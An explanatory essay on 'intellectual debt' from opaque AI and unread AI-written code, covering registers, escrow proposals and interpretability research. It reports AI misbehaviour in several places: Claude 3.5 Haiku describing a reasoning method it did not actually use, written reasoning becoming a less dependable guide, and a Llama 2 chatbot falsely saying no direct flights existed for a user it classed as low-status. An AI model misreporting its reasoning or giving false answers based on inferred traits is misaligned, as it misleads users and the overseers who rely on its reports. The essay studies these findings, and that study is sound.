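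Zittrain's third worry, that people will stop looking for explanations, still applies. Mathematicians want a proof to give them methods they can use elsewhere, as well as to show that a result is true. Someone who understood why this proof works would have a better idea of which other problems it could help with. If an AI can simply work on those problems too, mathematicians are under less pressure to understand the proof. On the other hand, the 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth as long as the first, appeared within five days, and a shorter proof is easier to study.

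Most of the answers that concern Zittrain come with nothing like this certainty. No one can prove in Lean that a mole is harmless.

### Systems that nobody can explain

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, took up Zittrain's term within months and changed its meaning. Lawrence (2020) writes in *Intellectual Debt and the Death of the Programmer* that people incur technical debt when they rush out a complex system without thinking about how they will maintain it, and intellectual debt when they do so without thinking about how they will explain it. He later shortened the definition of intellectual debt to "the inability to explain your software system" in his lecture notes, *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*.

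Lawrence credits Zittrain but disagrees with him about where the problem begins. He thinks engineers can deal with a single opaque model if they know what it is for. They can change one input and see whether the answer changes, or approximate the model near a particular case with a simple formula. They can also monitor its accuracy and retrain it when conditions change. He considers neglecting this work mostly a maintenance problem, and therefore technical debt.

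Lawrence blames the way engineers build large systems. They split a task into smaller ones and give each to a separate team, a practice called separation of concerns. Each team may understand its own part perfectly while nobody is concerned with the whole. His example is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, whose faulty figures contributed to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran local branches. Horizon was conventional software, and neither organisation could control it.

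By this definition, the Royal Bank of Scotland failure that Zittrain used to illustrate technical debt was intellectual debt. Lawrence's version has a practical advantage, because an organisation can be held responsible for explaining its own system and can design it with that in mind. But it leaves out much of what worried Zittrain. Changing the inputs to a skin-cancer model can reveal which features affect its answers, but not why those features are associated with cancer or whether the association will hold in patients unlike those in the data.

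### Code that nobody has read

Software engineers have recently run into a related problem, because AI now writes so much of their code. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) cites Amazon's 2024 report that its developers had shipped 79% of one tool's automatically generated code reviews without further changes. As Ginac notes, the code may have been correct, and the figure can't show whether anyone understood it.

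Storey, whose student team could no longer explain its own product, calls the loss of shared understanding cognitive debt. She draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that programmers hold a "theory" of their program, the knowledge that lets them explain it, change it and find its faults. A programmer who writes code by hand, even badly, has to build some of that theory, but one who accepts generated code does not. Storey stresses that no one person ever had to understand a whole system, and that developers have always copied code they only half understood. She thinks the gap can now grow faster and is harder to notice.

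The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the problem in his own projects, where he had an AI add entire features without reviewing how it had built them. This worked surprisingly well, but he lost track of what the projects could do and found each new feature harder to reason about.

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, looked for more accounts of this kind. They screened 135 sources for relevance and quality and analysed the 76 that remained, of which 58 were articles by practitioners. The writers described debt that built up unnoticed while the code worked and passed its tests, and was discovered only when somebody had to change the code or repair it during a breakdown. One writer contrasted a ten-minute fix by someone who understood the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody did. Many recommended keeping changes small enough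 to review and refusing to accept code until its author could explain it.

The study is more useful for learning what practitioners worry about than for estimating how common the problem is. People who write about AI tools may be unusually keen on them or unusually hostile, so Tavantzis and colleagues chose not to report frequencies. The accounts also aren't fully independent. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after a blog post by Storey, who co-wrote the study, popularised the term. Experiments give firmer support. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a controlled study in which developers who let AI steer their work completed their tasks but were significantly worse at explaining what they had done.

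Neither Storey nor Tavantzis and colleagues cite Zittrain. They trace the metaphor to Cunningham's technical debt, so cognitive debt seems to have developed separately from that idea rather than from Zittrain's. Ginac doesn't cite him either, and defines "epistemological debt" as the share of a system's behaviour that none of its maintainers can currently explain. The vocabulary is not settled, and in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model, the debt belongs to an individual and consists of work done with AI that the person could not reproduce, check or correct alone.

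The problem these writers describe differs from Zittrain's because a competent programmer usually could explain the generated code, but nobody has read it. With an opaque model, nobody may be able to explain why an answer is right, however hard they try. A team can therefore estimate and schedule the work of understanding generated code, but it can't schedule the discovery of why an opaque model's answer is right. The 17-million-line proof is more like unread code in this respect, since anyone with enough time could follow every step.

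Storey uses a further term, "intent debt", for goals and reasons that nobody wrote down, which reading the code may not reveal. A programmer can work out that a payment system waits three days before issuing a refund, but perhaps not whether a law requires the delay or somebody just picked a number. If the people who knew have left, or an AI made the choice and nobody asked why, the reason may be impossible to recover.

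## Can the debt be tracked and paid off?

As a first step, Zittrain wants a public balance sheet of the places where people rely on unexplained answers, because researchers can't choose which explanations to look for first until they know what others already depend on. Building owners in Britain must similarly locate and record asbestos, even if they leave it in place.

### The balance sheet and escrow

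He would then rank the entries by what is at stake. If a model suggests putting peanut butter and banana on a pizza, he is happy to eat it without looking for a theory, but if a model predicts illness, he thinks people should look for the theory even while they use the prediction. The ranking would need regular revision, because a rain forecast built for picnics becomes high-stakes once an ambulance service plans its shifts around it, and the forecaster may never hear about it.

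Listing a model doesn't help researchers who can't access it. Zittrain therefore suggests that once a hidden data set or algorithm reaches "a certain measure of public use", a library or university should hold a copy in escrow, keeping it for others under agreed conditions. Academics could study the copy and try to supply the missing theory, starting with the debts that look most precarious.

He offers two precedents. An inventor who wants a patent must publish how the invention works, and in return can stop others from copying it for a limited time. A city building department makes renovation plans available to the public, even for private buildings. But a company can forgo a patent and rely on trade-secret law, which protects information for as long as the company keeps it secret, and the owner of a valuable model has good reason to prefer that. So escrow would probably have to be compulsory,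 as filing building plans is. Limiting access to approved researchers might preserve the trade secret, but nobody can recall a leaked model, and the training data may include personal records that a library has no right to hold.

Zittrain doesn't say how much public use should trigger a deposit. One possible threshold is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission can consider that figure when deciding whether a model's developer should have extra safety duties, but those duties don't include depositing a copy for academics.

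### Registers and disclosure

The AI Act also comes closest to creating a balance sheet for intellectual debt. One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, is that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, for example about a job or a public benefit. Companies must enter "high-risk" systems, such as those used in schools, policing and the management of workers, in a central EU database before switching them on. Public bodies must register their use of these systems, while other users may do so voluntarily, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The public will be able to see most of the entries. The EU's 2026 amendments kept the duty to register systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

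Someone could therefore learn from the database that a welfare office uses a particular system, but not necessarily that a private employer uses one to sort CVs. The database also leaves out much of what worried Zittrain most. It covers a list of sensitive uses, whereas AI in a medical device usually counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. Medical devices have a separate EU database, but it was not designed to track unexplained answers.

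Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The delay is partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. They published the first standard only in October 2026. The start date for registration is less clear. A report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* says registration appears to have slipped to the second half of 2027, although the amendment left a separate article on registration unchanged, so the duty may have begun on 2 August 2026.

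Registration won't let outsiders study a model. *Database Registration*, an unofficial guide, lists what companies and public bodies must enter: details of the provider and the system, a declaration that the system meets the rules, and summaries of impact assessments. Companies must also prepare much fuller technical documentation, but they show it to regulators rather than the public. Regulators can demand the training data and, in limited circumstances, the source code. Zittrain might welcome this access, but regulators will use it to check whether a company has followed the law, and they have no duty to find out why the model's answers are right.

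Britain has a narrower register. In 2024 the government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments, though by policy rather than law. A department must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record describes what the tool does, why the department uses it, what data it needs and how staff oversee it. This is close to what Zittrain asked for, because each entry identifies a real use and the people responsible for it. But Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, and the standard doesn't cover private companies. The records also describe the models without including them.

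Disclosure by the companies that build the largest models is mostly voluntary, and it has been getting worse. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40.69, down from 58 the year before, partly because the team had changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

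Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and what effects they have. A balance sheet would most need the information on use and effects. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and components.

Outsiders can still study some models from low-scoring companies. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, but both release their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone with suitable hardware can examine them. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-ranked models on a widely used index in September 2026 were closed, but the next four had open weights. None of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. The explanation for a strange answer may lie in that data, as it did when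 the pneumonia model rated asthmatics as low-risk.

Outsiders still need a company's permission to test its most capable models. In *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government* (2026), Harvard Magazine asked Zittrain how much difference Anthropic's Mythos, which was not yet public, would make if it could exploit software flaws as the company's researchers claimed. He replied that it was hard to say while "bona fide researchers" could not test it. His escrow proposal was meant to prevent this.

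### Recording what passes between components

A register lists systems one at a time and records little about how they feed one another. Researchers at Cambridge, where Lawrence redefined intellectual debt in terms of whole software systems, are working on this problem. In *Mitigating Intellectual Debt in AI Systems*, Cabrera Jojoa blames the common practice of hiding each component's data behind an interface, which makes the data hard to follow from one component to the next.

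In the alternative, called data-oriented architecture, components communicate by writing to and reading from a shared record. Each entry can show which component wrote it, when, which earlier entries it drew on and who is responsible for it. Cabrera Jojoa demonstrates the architecture with a software library for AI agents. The library stores the state of the environment after every step, each agent's decision, and a link from each state to the next through the decision that led there.

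In a simple test, several agents explored a grid, each seeing only part of it, and shared what they found. A script then used the stored records to work out which agents' moves had revealed new squares and which had covered squares already explored. The script did not need access to the program that chose the moves, so it can analyse agents that follow simple rules as well as those that run on opaque models.

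Records like these would help with the undeclared consumers that troubled Google's engineers, and with Zittrain's fear of colliding systems. If the two Amazon booksellers had kept such a record, either could have seen that its price was driving up the other's. But rival sellers have little reason to share their records, and a grid is far simpler than a hospital or a market. The records also don't cover what happens inside each component, so an engineer can learn that one agent's move caused a collision without learning why that agent's model produced the move.

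### Looking inside a chatbot

Interpretability researchers try to answer that last question by examining the model itself. Weaver (2025) describes in *Inside the Black Box* how one such project, at Harvard, began. In 2023 the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. The reply addressed her as a man and recommended a suit, then switched to feminine forms once she suggested a dress. Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the model had an internal representation of the user's gender.

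In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for an internal representation of the user in a version of Llama 2, a chatbot model whose weights Meta had released. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of 5,120 numbers for every word or fragment. The team had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education or social class. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the numbers for its last word.

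They then trained linear probes, which are very simple models, to predict the user's traits from those numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of numbers, θ is the list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations outside their training data.

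A probe might pick up information that is present in a model but has no effect on its answers. To rule this out, the team shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction associated with a trait and compared the replies. With probes trained for this purpose, the replies changed as expected on 93% to 100% of the 30 test questions for each trait, as judged by a different model, GPT-4. In one case, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed that no direct flights were available.

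The team put these readings on a dashboard beside the chat window and let 19 people use it. After six turns of conversation, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, the display was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The display can be wrong about a user even when the probes read the model correctly. One man got suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female, so the model had apparently classified him as female.

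Participants also discovered biases that the researchers had not expected. When one participant set his social class to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day Maldives itinerary to eight days. Three participants got fuller answers after setting their gender to male. The study shows that people without training in interpretability can use a partial view of a model to find specific faults. It covered only one model and a small group of mostly young, highly educated people, so it can't show how common such biases are.

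Viégas and Wattenberg think partial views are often enough. A driver can use a fuel gauge without understanding the engine, and in *Dashboards for AI* (2025) they argue that chatbots need similar instruments. They acknowledge that a typical model may combine readable representations with "inscrutable memorized statistics" that no gauge will capture.

Zittrain tried the dashboard for a 2025 essay in The Atlantic, *What AI Thinks It Knows About You*. He asked the chatbot for baby-shower gift ideas, and the display showed him as young, female and middle-class. When he mentioned Manhattan's Upper East Side, the display moved him to a higher class and the chatbot suggested luxury brands. He then said that the baby was his boss's and that he would be coming by subway from a factory in Queens. The display changed to working-class and male, and the chatbot suggested a blanket or a thank-you card,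 according to Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing*.

He concluded that tools like this give governments and users more choices. While nobody could see inside a model, people more or less had to accept or reject its behaviour as a whole. Now they could ask companies to show users what a model has inferred about them and let users correct it. He also warned that a car dealer's chatbot might infer from a friendly conversation how much a customer was ready to spend, without the customer ever knowing.

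Zittrain later became less hopeful about full explanation than he had been in 2019. Bright Shiny Objects' *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025) quotes him as writing that if models were simple enough to understand, their answers would be so dull that understanding them might bring little benefit. Rudin's readable models for tabular data are a counterexample, but Zittrain may well be right about chatbots. His 2025 proposals fit this view, since people can correct a model's wrong assumption about them without fully understanding how the model works.

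However, the dashboard reduces the debt only partly, because it explains the chatbot but not the subject of its answer. A user can learn that the model has classed her as wealthy, but she can't tell from the dashboard whether the recommended gift is a good one.

### Learning something new from a model

People have sometimes gone further and learned something about the subject itself, such as chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it could have found ideas that people had missed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for such ideas in its network. They compared the network's internal numbers for a strong line of play with those for a weaker line from the same position, and looked for a pattern that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if an earlier version of AlphaZero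 could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. The sample was tiny, and the right answer was the move AlphaZero preferred, so some of the improvement may have come from the players getting used to AlphaZero's style. They also learned from moves, without a verbal explanation. A grandmaster who learns an idea this way can use it without the program, but may not be able to say why it works.

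A new antibiotic is a better example of a theory in Zittrain's sense. Catacutan and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, screened 10,747 molecules and found that one, enterololin, acts against *E. coli* and related gut bacteria while largely sparing others. At that point they had an answer without an explanation, as with modafinil. They then used DiffDock, a model that predicts how molecules attach to proteins. It predicted that enterololin attaches to a group of proteins that carry other proteins towards the bacterium's outer membrane.

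To test the prediction, the team let bacteria evolve resistance to the drug in the laboratory. The mutations occurred mostly in the genes for two proteins in that group, as expected if the drug worked by blocking the group. MIT News reported that the work on the mechanism took about six months, instead of the usual 18 months to two years or more.

Nobody had to understand DiffDock to make this discovery, because the model supplied only a hypothesis, which experiments then supported. An opaque model can therefore help clear one intellectual debt even though its own workings remain unexplained. The discovery is also some evidence against Zittrain's fear that machine learning will draw scientists away from theory, though it depended on a team that wanted to find the mechanism as well as the drug.

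### How much of a large model can researchers explain?

Some people object to calling these models black boxes. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* argues that engineers may lack precise control over a model's connections, but that this "doesn't mean we don't know how the systems work". Engineers know how they built and trained the model, as Zittrain said of Google's image classifier in 2019, but tracing a particular answer through billions of learned numbers is much harder.

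Researchers have made some progress in paying off the debt. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that it had found "features" inside one of its Claude models, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a very large set. When they artificially strengthened the bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge in answer to almost anything, which showed that the feature affected its output.

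A year later the company's researchers traced how such features combine to produce an answer. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one approximating the total and the other working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its reply instead described the school method of carrying the one. The reasoning that models write out before answering is also becoming a less dependable guide to how they reach their answers.

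The same researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small part of what happened inside the model. Explaining a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. At that rate, researchers can examine only a tiny share of the answers that people rely on, so they would need Zittrain's ranking by stakes to decide which ones.

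More detailed methods have not always been more useful. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that simple linear probes, the kind behind the Harvard dashboard, detected users' harmful intentions better than sparse autoencoders did. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at the company said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now prefer to choose a concrete safety problem and judge a method by whether it measurably helps, even if much of the model remains unexplained.
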